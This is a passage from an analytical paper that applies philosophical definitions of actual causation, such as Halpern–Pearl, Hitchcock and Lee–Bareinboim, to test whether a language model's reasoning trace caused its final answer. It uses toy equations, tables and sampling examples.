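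One way to restore the trace as a full cause is to test for a more specific outcome. In one version of Halpern's forest fire example, extra variables can describe the fire's intensity, which may depend on both the lightning and the match. Similarly, a model may be more confident when its trace and its direct calculation agree.

Suppose the right answer needs 50 points to win but 120 to reach a probability of 0.99. If the direct route supplies 100 points and the trace supplies 60, the trace is only part of a cause of the answer, but it is a but-for cause of the high probability. Researchers can measure this without blocking anything. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that the trace made the model confident in its answer, not that the trace produced the answer.

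#### Idle parts of causes

Looking for parts of causes as well as whole ones brings back some of the idle events that freezing removed. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, a factory machine cuts off Fred's finger, a hospital sews it back on, and a month later it works. Larry the Loanshark might have been waiting outside the factory to cut off the finger and throw it away, but the accident would have sent Fred to the hospital before Larry could reach him. In fact, Larry was not there. Leaving out the steps in between, the finger works when

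accident ∨ no Larry.

Under the original and updated definitions, the accident is a cause of the finger working, because it would have saved the finger if Larry had been waiting. Halpern and Pearl don't discuss the later, modified definition, but under it the accident is part of a cause, together with Larry's absence. Removing the accident or adding Larry changes nothing on its own, but Fred loses his finger if both changes are made. Protection against a threat that never existed is often called "bogus prevention".

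A trace can contain the same pattern. Suppose a model makes a slip, notices it, and rechecks its whole calculation before giving the right answer. The recheck would have caught a second mistake, but there wasn't one. The slip then counts as a cause of the right answer under the older definitions and as part of a cause under the modified one, although it only created extra work. This could easily happen in long traces, where models often go back over their steps. But the slip would get credit in a test only if the researcher both removed it and planted a second mistake.

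Halpern and Pearl address this by letting the modeller rule out some settings, such as any in which Larry is waiting. They add that if people commonly lost fingers this way, it would be more reasonable to call the accident a cause. By the same reasoning, whether the slip deserves any credit depends on how often the model makes a second mistake that only a recheck would catch. Halpern and Hitchcock replace the list of excluded settings with a ranking of situations by how normal they are. Either approach can exclude the slip, but both need information about what is typical for the model, which the equations do not contain.

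## Can identical equations describe both a used step and an idle one?

Two stories can share the same equations and actual values, yet people may still say that an event caused the outcome in one and did nothing in the other. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism. Such stories are *structural twins*. A definition that uses only equations and values must give twins the same verdict, so it cannot match both judgments, however carefully it restricts contingencies. The trace versions below are new applications of the published stories.

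### An antidote with no poison to neutralise

An assassin plans to poison a victim's coffee but decides against it. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, uses this story as an example of bogus prevention. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the victim's survival.

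Let N mean that no poison goes in, B that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V that the victim survives. Then V = N ∨ B, and N and B are both 1. The equation and values are the same for a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started.

Similarly, suppose a model writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17" in its trace, adds "Check: 17 − 5 = 12, and 12 ÷ 4 = 3", and answers 17. The check would have caught an error, but the model didn't make one.

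| Story | One input (actual value 1) | The other input (actual value 1) | Outcome, if either input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fire | Lightning strikes | A match drops | The forest burns |
| Coffee | No poison goes in | The antidote goes in | The victim survives |
| Two working routes | The direct route delivers 17 | The trace states 17 | The answer is right |
| Idle check | The working has no error | The trace has a check that would fix one | The answer is right |

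The original and updated definitions count every input in the table as a cause, and the modified definition counts each as part of one. That is acceptable for a trace that supplied the answer alongside the direct route, but the check did not change the answer. Halpern does not find the modified definition's verdict on the antidote so unreasonable, since the victim would have died if poisoned without the antidote, but he accepts that others may disagree.

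An extra variable can separate this pair. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding PN, for "the antidote neutralises poison", so that

- PN = ¬N ∧ B
- V = N ∨ PN

In the actual story, PN is 0. To test the antidote under the older definitions, we suppose the poison goes in. The victim then survives with the antidote and dies without it. But if we return PN to 0, the victim dies even with the antidote, so the sufficiency condition fails, as it did for Billy's throw. Under the modified definition, we can hold PN at 0 and add the poison. The victim then dies, so the absence of poison is a cause on its own, and the antidote is not even part of a cause.

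For the trace, the extra variable would be "the check corrects an error". Adding it gives the check the same equations as the idle trace in the direct-route-first model. If the language model writes its checks down, a researcher can often read whether one changed anything. A check only in the language model's internal states would be much harder to record.

### An antidote that prompts the poisoning

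Extra variables help less with the other pair of twins. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version, two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. One adds an antidote to the victim's drink, and the other adds poison only after the antidote is in. The victim survives. Most people, though by no means all, say that the antidote did not cause the survival, because without it there would have been no poison. Philosophers call this kind of case a *short circuit*.

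If P means that the poison goes in, the equations are P = B and V = B ∨ ¬P.

Now compare the earlier story in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not. This is *early preemption*, meaning that the backup stands down before it has started. With WB for "the window breaks", the equations are BT = ¬ST and WB = ST ∨ BT. They look different from the bodyguards' equations, but only because P describes the presence of poison. If we use N = ¬P, for "the drink stays free of poison", we get

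- N = ¬B
- V = B ∨ N

These are Suzy and Billy's equations with other letters, and the actual values match too.

| Story | X = 1 | Y = ¬X, so Y = 0 | X ∨ Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | Suzy throws | Billy throws | The window breaks |
| Short circuit | The antidote goes in | The drink stays free of poison | The victim survives |
| Trace | The model writes a trace | The direct route delivers the answer | The answer is right |

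All three definitions count X = 1 as a cause in every row, because holding Y at 0 and removing X prevents the outcome. For the bodyguards, this means imagining that the second bodyguard adds poison even though there is no antidote, which he would not do.

In the trace version, the model could have answered 17 immediately. Once it starts writing, it stops working out the total from the question and later takes the 17 from its trace. If the unused direct route from question to answer is like Billy, the trace produced the answer and the backup was not needed. If it is like the clean drink, writing the trace shut off a route that would have been enough, and the trace then supplied the answer in its place.

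Writing a trace is distinct from what the trace contains. Hitchcock adds a variable for Suzy's rock flying through the air. If the rock vanished on the way, Billy would already have decided not to throw, so the window would survive. Similarly, if someone changes the written 17 to 18 after the direct route has shut down, the answer becomes wrong. The written 17 therefore passes the but-for test, although the model would have given the same answer if it had written no trace.

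Corrupting the trace would strongly affect the answer even though removing it would have no effect, and both findings would be correct. The corruption result matters more for monitoring, because it shows that the trace was on the causal path to the answer, while the comparison with and without a trace matters more for deciding whether longer outputs are worth paying for. People disagree over whether the trace "produced" the answer or only undid interference it had itself caused. Much of that disagreement comes from confusing whether the answer was reached through the trace with whether having a trace changed the answer.

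This does not distinguish the two stories, though, because they would again have the same equations if we added a variable for whether the antidote is still in the drink when the victim swallows it.

### Ranking situations by how normal they are

In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hall (2007) argues that standard accounts based on structural equations fail to distinguish a system's default state, such as Billy doing nothing, from a departure, such as poison in a drink. This distinction seems relevant here.

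Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, turns this into a rule. He starts from an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people imagining how an event might have gone otherwise tend to change what was exceptional rather than what was routine. In Halpern's framework, a *world* gives a value to every variable in the model, and it does not have to obey the equations. Changing the candidate cause and setting the contingency produces a *witness world*, in which the outcome does not occur. The necessity condition now also requires that

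witness world ⪰ actual world,

where ⪰ means "is at least as normal as".

Halpern illustrates the rule with a hospital of 100 doctors. The hospital assigns doctor 1 to a patient, but doctor 1 forgets to treat him and he stays ill. Any of the other 99 could have treated him as well, so without the rule every one of them is a cause of his illness. Halpern gives each world a rank, with higher ranks for less normal worlds:

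- rank 1 if the assigned doctor treats the patient
- rank 2 if nobody treats him, which is what happened
- rank 3 if a doctor without the assignment treats him

The rule allows the world in which doctor 1 treats the patient and excludes the one in which doctor 7 does. If the hospital had assigned doctor 7, the rule would do the reverse. Which settings are far-fetched depends on the circumstances, so a fixed list of them won't work.

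Halpern considered requiring the witness world to be strictly more normal than the actual one. But under this requirement, no voter would be a cause of A's six-to-five victory over B if all voting patterns were equally normal.

#### Applying the rule to the twins

Halpern's numerical ranks do not support his conclusion that the antidote is not a cause in the poisoned coffee example. He gives rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them, and rank 2 to worlds with both. The actual world contains only the antidote and the witness world contains only the poison, so both have rank 1, and his rule admits the witness. To exclude it, he would have to rank poison as less normal than an antidote.

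Halpern and Hitchcock's later version avoids this by allowing some worlds to be incomparable. The actual world has the less typical value for the antidote, and the witness world has the less typical value for the poison. Neither world is at least as normal as the other, so the witness is inadmissible and the antidote is not a cause. In the forest fire, the witness world has no lightning and no match. It is more typical than the actual world in both respects, so the lightning is still a cause.

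If we say only that antidotes and poison are both untypical in the bodyguard example, the witness world looks more normal than the actual one, since it has the same poison and no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank the second bodyguard's possible behaviours. Most typically he never adds poison, less typically he adds it only after the antidote, and least typically he adds it whatever happens. The witness world fits only the least typical behaviour, which makes it incomparable with the actual world, so the rule excludes it.

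The same approach still gives the usual verdict in preemption cases. Never throwing rocks at windows is more typical than standing ready to throw one, so a world in which neither Suzy nor Billy throws is normal.

When a model writes a trace, the witness world is one in which it writes nothing and the direct route still does not produce the answer. On a hard question that world may be quite ordinary, and writing the trace then counts as a cause, provided the model often answers without writing. On 3 × 4 + 5 it would be strange for a capable model to write nothing and still fail, so the rule excludes that world as a witness. The equations are the same in both cases, and whether writing the trace counts as a cause depends on what the model usually does.

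Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, criticises the arguments that Halpern and others give for adding a normality ordering to structural equations. The coffee story gives these doubts some support, since one extra variable was enough to resolve it, a solution Halpern and Hitchcock themselves call "arguably preferable". The bodyguard story is a better argument for normality, because Halpern and Hitchcock's extra variable for the second bodyguard's intentions gives the desired verdict only if those intentions are also ranked.

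### Is a network with a blocked route normal?

A normality rule may exclude far too much when applied to a network. Suppose the trace and the direct route both supply 17. A blocked-route test shows that the trace contributed by considering a world in which the trace is wrong and the direct route is off. Both normally work on an easy sum, so this world is less normal than the actual one. The normality rule therefore excludes it, and the trace no longer counts as a cause or part of one, even though it helped supply the answer.

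The forest fire avoids this problem only because lightning and arson are rare. The verdict on the trace changes with what one takes to be normal:

| What is normal | Actual run: right trace, working direct route | Witness world: wrong trace, no direct route | Does the rule admit the witness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes work (an easy sum) | Normal in both respects | Abnormal in both | No |
| Both routes fail (a very hard problem) | Abnormal in both respects | Normal in both | Yes |
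| Only the trace works | Abnormal in one respect | Abnormal in one | No |
| The model should answer only from a correct trace | One fault | One fault | Only if bypassing the trace is the worse fault |

On an easy sum, the rule excludes the used trace, and because errors are rare, it excludes the idle check too. This is especially unhelpful because the aim was to tell the two apart. Recording whether the check corrected anything would distinguish them no matter how common errors are.

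The problem also arises without blocking. Suppose there is no direct route, and corrupting a trace changes the answer. If correct traces are normal and corrupted ones are not, the rule excludes even this witness, so the trace does not count as a cause although it passes the but-for test. A referee raised the general worry with Halpern and Hitchcock that a typical event could never be a cause if its absence would be atypical.

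They reply that the equations already record every dependence, and that the concept of an actual cause is useful partly because it is selective. People blame a fire on the match and ignore the oxygen, unless the fire starts in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen. This selectivity fits how people explain fires, but it is a poor fit for a researcher who wants to know if an answer depended on a trace, because the researcher also needs to know about dependences that people normally ignore.

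#### Ways to keep the test

One reply is that a world specifies the values of variables, not how they came about. Unless the modeller adds a variable for the attention mask, the witness world specifies only that the direct route delivered nothing, which can also happen without a mask. For Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely solved the school-maths problems described earlier without a trace, the direct route usually delivered nothing.

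This solves the problem with the block, but the corrupted trace may still be abnormal. The researcher could replace it with a more ordinary alternative, such as no trace, if the model often answers without one. With both changes, the rule could admit the witness. The rule would still exclude the witness for 3 × 4 + 5, because it would be unusual for a model to fail to find that answer directly.

Another reply is to read "normal" as "working as intended". In their earlier paper, Halpern and Hitchcock list several kinds of norm, including statistical regularities, moral rules, institutional policies, and standards of proper functioning for things like hearts and spark plugs. If a developer intends a model to reason in the trace so that monitors can read the reasoning, a working direct route is a fault, however often it occurs. Blocking that route brings the network closer to its intended state.

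That reading alone is not enough to rescue the test, because the developer presumably also intends the trace to be correct. The actual run then has one fault, a working direct route, and the witness world has a different one, a wrong trace. The same pattern excluded the antidote in the coffee as a cause.

To admit the witness, the developer has to add that hidden reasoning is a worse fault than an open mistake. Halpern and Hitchcock allow such comparisons, and in a legal example they rank malice as less normal than negligence, and negligence as less normal than a careless failure to notice spilled petrol. Treating hidden reasoning as the worse fault seems defensible for a system that relies on monitoring, though a customer who only wants correct answers might well reverse the ranking.

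The most modest reply is that the ordering never affects what would happen under an intervention. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately separate the equations, which describe the results of interventions, from the ordering, which determines which results can support a claim of actual causation. A researcher can still block the direct route, corrupt the trace, and report that the answer changed. The rule limits only whether the researcher can then call the trace a cause.

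For a single event, the added rule can only remove a verdict of "cause". An idle trace that has failed the sufficiency condition therefore still doesn't count as a cause, but a trace that the model used could stop counting as one.

### Whose idea of normal?

If the verdict depends on what the system is for, it also depends on the tester's purposes. An experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock describe, shows how much a rule can matter. In its scenario, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants are allowed to take but professors are not. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, leaving none, and later the receptionist cannot write down an important message.

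Both acts pass the but-for test, because removing either one would have prevented the problem. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the claim that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same claim about the assistant −1.2. When the story allowed both to take pens, the ratings moved closer together. People became more willing to say the assistant caused the problem, although only the rule for professors had changed.

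A verdict on a trace could change in the same way. If a developer dropped its policy against answering directly, the trace in an old run might no longer count as a cause, even though every recorded number stayed the same. Halpern and Hitchcock concede in the earlier paper that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. A developer could use such a ranking to dismiss an unwelcome result.

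Halpern and Hitchcock answer that people should look for objectivity in the equations, not in claims about actual causation. Saying which event was the actual cause is more like assigning responsibility, and a lawyer who does so has to defend the norms behind the claim. Hitchcock likewise thinks that actual causation may be partly subjective, but that the underlying causal structure is still objective.

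This is a reasonable defence of the concept but not of using it as a measurement. Two laboratories with the same recordings of a run should not disagree about whether the model used its trace just because one of them prefers open reasoning. Norms seem more useful later, when deciding what to fix first. If a trace and a direct route both supplied a harmful answer, it makes sense to start with the one that was not supposed to be there.

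Researchers who want to use normality in the test itself can limit the damage by stating the normality ordering before they run it. They can also publish what happened in each altered run, so a reader with a different idea of normal can recompute the verdict.

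## Would another definition of causation do better?

Some authors keep the equations and the actual values, and still set variables by hand, but replace the Halpern–Pearl conditions. Their definitions differ most on events that switch between two routes to the same outcome. As before, the verdicts on traces come from applying the published definitions to new cases.

### The railway switch

As a train approaches, an engineer flips a switch, so the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have anyway. The usual verdict, which Hall shares, is that the flip did not cause the arrival.

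Halpern shows that the formal verdict depends on how one describes the tracks:

| Variables used for the tracks | Is the flip a cause? Original and updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| One, for which track the train takes | No | No |
| Two, for whether each track is blocked | Yes | No |
| Two, for whether the train goes down each track | Yes | Yes |

In the second model, the older definitions let us suppose that the left track is blocked, and the arrival then depends on the flip. The modified definition doesn't, because the left track was clear. In the third model, let F mean that she flips the switch, L that the train goes left and R that it goes right:

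- L = ¬F
- R = F
- arrival = L ∨ R

Even the modified definition counts the flip as a cause. L was actually 0, and if we hold L at 0 and undo the flip, the train goes down neither track and never arrives.

Halpern would exclude that last setting as abnormal, since a train should go left when the switch points left. But excluding abnormal settings doesn't always help. If both tracks are blocked and the train fails to arrive, the older definitions count the flip as a cause of the failure, because the flip would have mattered if the left track had been clear. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so a normality ranking does not exclude this setting.

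Something similar happens when a model works out 18 × 5. Suppose its trace opens with "Round 18 up to 20" and continues with 100 − 10 = 90. If a researcher changes the opening to "Multiply by 10, then halve", the model writes 180 ÷ 2 = 90 instead. But if the researcher also blocks the halving steps, which were absent from the original run, there is no working left to produce the 90. A test that freezes variables can therefore count a line as a cause of the answer when the line only determined which of two valid methods the model used. Long traces probably contain many such lines.

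### One path at a time

*The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) responds to David Lewis's view that a chain of but-for dependences is enough for causation. In one counterexample Hitchcock discusses, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. Each step depends on the one before, but the bite did not cause the explosion.

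Hitchcock's alternative is to pick a single path of arrows from the candidate cause to the outcome, hold every variable off that path at its actual value, and apply the but-for test. If the outcome changes, he calls the path an *active route*. In his preemption example, a trainee assassin shoots someone while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if he doesn't. If the trainee had not fired and the supervisor had still held back, the victim would have lived, so the trainee's shot is a cause of the death.

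For the two-route models described earlier, Hitchcock's basic definition is the same as the frozen-route test. It counts the trace as a cause in the trace-first model but not when the trace is idle or unread. When both routes operate, it counts neither the trace nor the direct route as a cause, and it doesn't allow joint causes, so it can't count the two together. Hitchcock also offers a looser version that lets the frozen variables take some other values, and it counts both as causes.

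The railway flip is a cause under Hitchcock's definition if each track has its own variable. The dog bite is also a cause if each hand's press has its own variable, because we can then freeze the right hand at "does not press" and remove the bite.

Halpern found a more basic problem. Suppose A determines both B and C, and D occurs if either of them does:

- B = A
- C = A
- D = B ∨ C

If A is 1, changing it to 0 also changes D to 0, so A passes the but-for test, the simplest test of causation. But A is not a cause of D under Hitchcock's definition, where we test one path at a time. There are two paths from A to D, and whichever one we test, the variable on the other is frozen at 1 and keeps D at 1.

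Testing one path at a time would often miss causes in traces, because traces repeat results. Suppose a model writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 + 5 = 17", then "Check: 5 + 12 = 17", and answers 17 if either of the last two lines gives 17. Changing the 12 to 13 changes both lines and the answer. Testing one line at a time, with the other frozen at 17, shows no effect. The problem is worse inside a network, where a later position can draw on the 12 at many layers, each giving a different path. An experimenter would also have to record and restore everything that reached the answer by any path except the one being tested.

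### Keeping the path unchanged

While criticising structural-equation accounts, Hall considers a definition he calls the *H-account*. (He then proposes a different theory, to which Hitchcock gives counterexamples in *Structural Equations and Causation: Six Counterexamples* (2009).) In Halpern's formulation, the H-account also follows a path, but it lets us set variables off the path to values they did not actually have, as long as every variable on the path keeps its actual value until we change the candidate cause. The original Halpern–Pearl definition requires only the outcome to keep its actual value.

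The H-account classifies all four two-route cases correctly. When both routes operate, blocking the direct route leaves RT and the answer unchanged, and corrupting the trace then makes the answer wrong, so the trace is a cause. It is also a cause in the trace-first model, where we only need to hold the direct route at its actual value. In the direct-route-first model, blocking the direct route makes the answer draw on the trace, which raises RT from 0 to 1. We therefore can't block that route under the H-account, and the idle trace is not a cause. An unread trace is not a cause either, because it has no path to the answer.

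It still counts the railway flip as a cause when each track has its own variable, because freezing L at its actual value changes nothing on the path through R.

The H-account is known to fail in the earlier example of the two votes and the counting machine. Removing one vote changes the recorded total, which is on the path, so the account doesn't allow the removal and counts neither vote as a cause.

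A language model has something like this counting machine, because it gives each possible answer a score before choosing one. Suppose the right answer's score is S = RT + RD and the model gives that answer if S is at least 1. When both routes operate, blocking the direct route lowers S from 2 to 1, so the model gives the same answer with less confidence. Merely including S as a variable means that the trace is no longer a cause under the H-account.

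In real networks, a block will nearly always change the score at least slightly. An experimenter would have to measure every quantity between the trace and the answer and decide how much change to ignore. If the experimenter ignores none, the H-account will almost never count a trace as a cause when a direct route also contributed to the answer.

### Forgetting that the outcome occurred

Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, do not ask whether the outcome disappears without the candidate cause. They remove the information that the outcome occurred and ask whether the candidate brings it back. Both events must have happened, and the test then works as follows:

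1. Forget enough of the actual values that the equations no longer settle whether the outcome occurred.
2. Set the candidate cause to its actual value by hand. The outcome must now follow, whatever the forgotten values might be.
3. The outcome must still follow if we also set any other variables to their actual values.
4. The candidate's absence must not be able to bring the outcome back from some other set of remembered facts that left it open.

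When both routes operate, we can forget everything. Setting T to 1 then guarantees the right answer whether or not the direct route works, so the trace is a cause by itself, not just part of one. The trace-first model gives the same result.

In the direct-route-first model, the trace fails the test because of step 3. Setting T to 1 would otherwise also seem to guarantee the right answer, because the trace takes over whenever the direct route fails. But step 3 lets us return RT to its actual value of 0, and the answer then depends on the direct route, which we have forgotten. The reading check rules out an idle trace in the same way.

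The simple railway switch fails at step 1. However much we forget, the train goes down one track or the other, so its arrival is never in doubt. Some critics reply that real tracks can fail. For the two ways of working out 18 × 5, let F mean that the opening line chooses rounding, H that the model can carry out the rounding method and G that it can carry out the halving method:

- R = F ∧ H
- L = G ∧ ¬F
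- right answer = L ∨ R

Choosing rounding brings the right answer back if we remember only H, and choosing halving does so if we remember only G. Step 4 therefore rejects the opening line as a cause. Andreas and Günther added this step because their first version of the definition counted this kind of switch as a cause.

These are good results, but the test is hard to carry out. A blocked-route test sets the direct route to one value, whereas Step 2 requires the trace to produce the right answer for every value that the forgotten part of the network might take, including cases where the direct route supplies a wrong answer. In practice, an experimenter could only sample those values, and would still need equations to determine which combinations are possible.

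Andreas and Günther admit their definition does not solve the problem of structural twins, so the idle check in a trace still counts as a cause. They doubt that normality is the right remedy and suggest distinguishing events from absences. That might help with the check, since "the working has no error" looks like an absence and "the direct route delivers 17" looks like an event. But they had not worked out the distinction, and it is hard to say what would count as an absence in a network's internal states.

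### Asking what produced the outcome

Another group of definitions starts from the *NESS test*, the legal idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens built on it in 2018. Their definition requires that a chain of such links connect the candidate to the outcome, and that at least one alternative to the candidate would not have produced the same outcome through its own chain.

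This correctly rejects the railway flip as a cause, because leaving the switch alone would also have produced the arrival. However, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, point out that it also rejects Suzy's throw, because her not throwing would have let Billy's rock shatter the bottle. By the same reasoning, the trace in the trace-first model does not count as a cause of the answer, although the answer came from it.

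Beckers revised the definition in 2021 so that the alternative only has to fail along the same path. Under this revision, Suzy's throw and the trace count as causes again, but so does the railway flip. To apply either version, an experimenter would need to know which inputs are enough to fix each step regardless of the other inputs. Some partial contributions also don't count under the NESS test. Dyrkolbotn notes that half a lethal dose of poison doesn't count when someone else supplies a full one. By the same logic, a trace that added 60 points would not count when the direct route had already supplied more than enough.

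#### The 2026 production test

Lee and Bareinboim combine dependence with production. Their definition has three conditions:

- **Dependence.** Changing the candidate, together with some other variables if necessary, removes the outcome. The other variables can take any values, but they must be ones that changing the candidate alone would leave as they are. No smaller part of the combined change may be able to remove the outcome.
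- **Production.** On some path from the candidate to the outcome, every variable in between changes and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- **Asymmetry.** If the alternative to the candidate had been actual, it must not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

Flipping the railway switch changes both L and R, so we can't freeze either of them. The train then arrives whichever way the switch points, so the flip fails the dependence condition. If the model instead has variables for whether each track is clear, the flip passes that condition but fails asymmetry, because leaving the switch alone would also have passed the dependence condition.

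This definition rules out the frozen-route test for the trace-first model, because corrupting the trace changes RD from 0 to 1. We can block D instead, since the trace does not affect it. Corrupting the trace then lowers RT from 1 to 0 and makes the answer wrong, so the trace is a cause. In the direct-route-first model, RT is 0 both in the original run and when we block D and corrupt the trace. Nothing between the trace and the answer changes, so the idle trace fails the production condition. When both routes operate, the trace is a cause.

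To run this test, an experimenter would start with a corrupt-only run to find what the trace affects. The rest is a blocked-route test with one extra comparison, between RT in the original run and RT with both routes disabled. This is easier than the reading check in one way, because it requires recording RT but not restoring it. But in a real network RT is a long list of numbers, and almost any intervention will change some of them. An idle trace could easily pass unless the experimenter can tell which changes matter.

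Partial contributions remain a problem. In the earlier example, the right answer needed 80 points, and the direct route supplied 100 and the trace 60. If the direct route could have supplied nothing, the trace is not a cause, because removing that route alone would prevent the right answer. If the direct route could have dropped only to 50, the trace is a cause. Dyrkolbotn's objection to the modified definition therefore applies here too.

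Andreas and Günther's definition had already given the expected results for switches, preemption and overdetermination, so Lee and Bareinboim's belief that theirs is the first of this kind to handle all three correctly seems doubtful. Both definitions also have trouble with a form of preemption that closely resembles a switch.

#### When Billy holds back

Suppose that Billy will throw at the bottle only if Suzy does not, and Suzy throws. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, her throw did not cause the bottle to shatter. They accept this verdict for the simple model because her throw determines which of two routes operates, just as the railway switch does. They suggest two ways to recover the usual verdict that her throw was a cause.

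One option is to make the outcome more specific, so that it records whose throw shattered the bottle. For example, a server might receive a file from Alice, then one from Bob, and keep only the first. If the outcome is "Alice's file is there", only Alice's upload is a cause. If the outcome is "some file is there", both uploads are causes. This is less useful for a language model, because an answer of "17" looks the same whichever route produced it. Halpern and Pearl also thought this kind of fix bordered on cheating.

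Their other suggestion comes from the law, which often treats a person's free choice as a fresh starting point. We could then hold Billy's decision fixed even though Suzy's throw influenced it. No component of a network makes a free choice in that sense, so the suggestion has no obvious counterpart there.

### Where the disagreement goes

To compare the definitions, the table uses separate variables for the two methods and the basic equations for the two routes. None of the definitions counts an idle or unread trace as a cause.

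| Definition | Opening line picks a method | Both routes operate | Trace first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Hitchcock, basic version | Cause | No | Cause |
| H-account | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens | No | Cause | No |
| Beckers, 2021 | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Andreas and Günther | No | Cause | Cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim | No | Cause | Cause |

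The last two definitions look best, but on the two-route cases they only match the original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions. Their advantage is their verdict on the opening line, and that verdict is fragile because a small change gives the trace-first model the same equations as a switch.

In the trace-first model, the direct route stands down because the answer has already drawn on the trace. Suppose instead that it stands down earlier, as soon as the number in the trace looks right. If H now means that the answer manages to read the trace, the equations are:

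- RT = T ∧ H
- RD = D ∧ ¬T
- A = RT ∨ RD

These are the equations for the two ways of working out 18 × 5, with T in place of the opening line. Andreas and Günther's definition and Lee and Bareinboim's must therefore classify the trace as a switch rather than a cause of the answer, even though the 17 in the answer came from the trace. The modified definition and Hitchcock's still count the trace as a cause. If we leave H out of the model, Andreas and Günther's definition also counts the trace as a cause.

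So no rival definition settles the trace cases. The better ones move the disagreement from which variables one may hold fixed to which variables belong in the model. Lee and Bareinboim largely concede this when they call the difference between preemption and switching "a modeling question, not a definitional one".

That is some progress, because an experiment can help with the modelling question. A researcher could leave the correct trace in place but mask the answer's attention to it, as Jia and colleagues did for one of their measures. If the direct route stays available until the answer uses the trace, it will take over and the answer will stay right. If it has already shut down by then, the answer will go wrong. Masking the trace could have side effects, as masking the question does, so this experiment would need the same controls.

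In the version where the direct route shuts down early, every definition in the table counts the *reading* of the trace, RT = 1, as a cause, because the answer would have been wrong without it. The definitions disagree only about whether the trace's content is also a cause. Without choosing a definition, a researcher can report that the answer depended on reading the trace and that changing the trace earlier would have activated the direct route.

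## Can the definitions be applied to sampled answers and long traces?

The Halpern–Pearl definitions assume that the context determines every other value, but a language model's output usually depends on chance. The model gives each possible next token a probability and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can lead to different traces and answers.

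Long traces are also harder to test, because any set of steps might be the witness that shows another step to be a cause. The models of two routes had only five variables, but a real trace can have dozens of steps.

### One corruption, several verdicts

Suppose a model with an intact trace answers 17 with probability 0.9 and 18 with probability 0.1. Corrupting the trace changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. In the run we want to explain, the trace was intact and the model answered 17.

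One way to remove chance is to set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The model then answers 17 with either trace, so the trace fails the but-for test. This result is correct for a model that always runs at temperature zero, but it hides the trace's large effect on the answers of a model that samples.

Another way is to keep sampling and treat the random numbers as part of the context. Software generates these numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, so reusing the seed reproduces them. It can divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as wide as that token's probability, and pick the token whose interval contains the random number. If the interval for 17 comes first, the model answers 17 for numbers below 0.9 with the intact trace and below 0.6 with the corrupted one. If the interval for 18 comes first, it answers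 17 for numbers above 0.1 with the intact trace and above 0.4 with the corrupted one.

| Random number | Effect of corruption if 17 comes first | Effect if 18 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | Answer changes to 18 |
| 0.7 | Answer changes to 18 | None |

The definitions apply unchanged, and each column gives a definite verdict on every run. But the verdicts depend on the order in which the software lists the tokens, which is unrelated to how the model used its trace.

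Bürger and colleagues make a related objection to labelling single responses this way. Two seeds can produce the same trace and answer, yet after a change to the prompt, one may lead to a new answer while the other does not. Long texts make this worse, because once a single token differs, all the later random numbers apply to a different text. Temperature zero doesn't solve the problem, since a small change in the probabilities can still switch one token and change the text that follows.

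A better option is to treat the probability as the outcome. The text and the network's weights determine the probabilities, apart from rounding, and chance enters only when the software picks a token. "The model gives 17 a probability of at least 0.8" is therefore an ordinary event with a definite cause. The intact trace is a but-for cause of this event, because the probability is 0.9 with the trace intact and 0.6 otherwise, but it is not a but-for cause of "at least 0.5". Since the result depends on the threshold, researchers should choose it in advance or just report both probabilities. The blocked-route and frozen-route tests work the same way, but compare probabilities instead of answers.

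If the answer is a single token straight after the trace, a researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can read the answer's probability directly. If the model first writes more reasoning, the researcher has to sample many continuations and count the answers. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* replaces a step, samples several continuations, and scores the step as 1 minus their average success. If only right answers count as success, the example would score 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

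That formula is exact only if the intact trace always leads to the right answer, and the method checks this with a single attempt. Here the intact trace succeeds 90% of the time. The probability that the answer would be right with the intact trace and wrong with the corrupted one is then between 0.3 and 0.4, and the score is the upper limit, 0.4.

### How often did the influence operate?

Bürger and colleagues give up on single responses and ask how often an influence operated across many. Let p₁₁ be the probability of a chosen answer when the prompt contains some fact, and p₀₁ the probability when it does not, with the model writing a trace both times. When the fact makes the answer more likely, the *excess fraction*, a measure borrowed from epidemiology, is

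R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁.

If we use the formula for an intact and a corrupted trace instead, the example gives (0.9 − 0.6)/0.9, or one third. The model can get the answer at least 60% of the time without the intact trace, so only the other 30 percentage points, a third of all the right answers, must be due to it.

R is only a lower bound on how often the model relies on a piece of evidence. In an example from Bürger and colleagues, a model always reaches the right diagnosis when it has a certain laboratory value and does so half the time without it, so R is 0.5. The same two probabilities would result if the model relied on the value in half its responses and on other evidence in the rest, or if it relied on the value every time but the other evidence would have been enough in half the cases.

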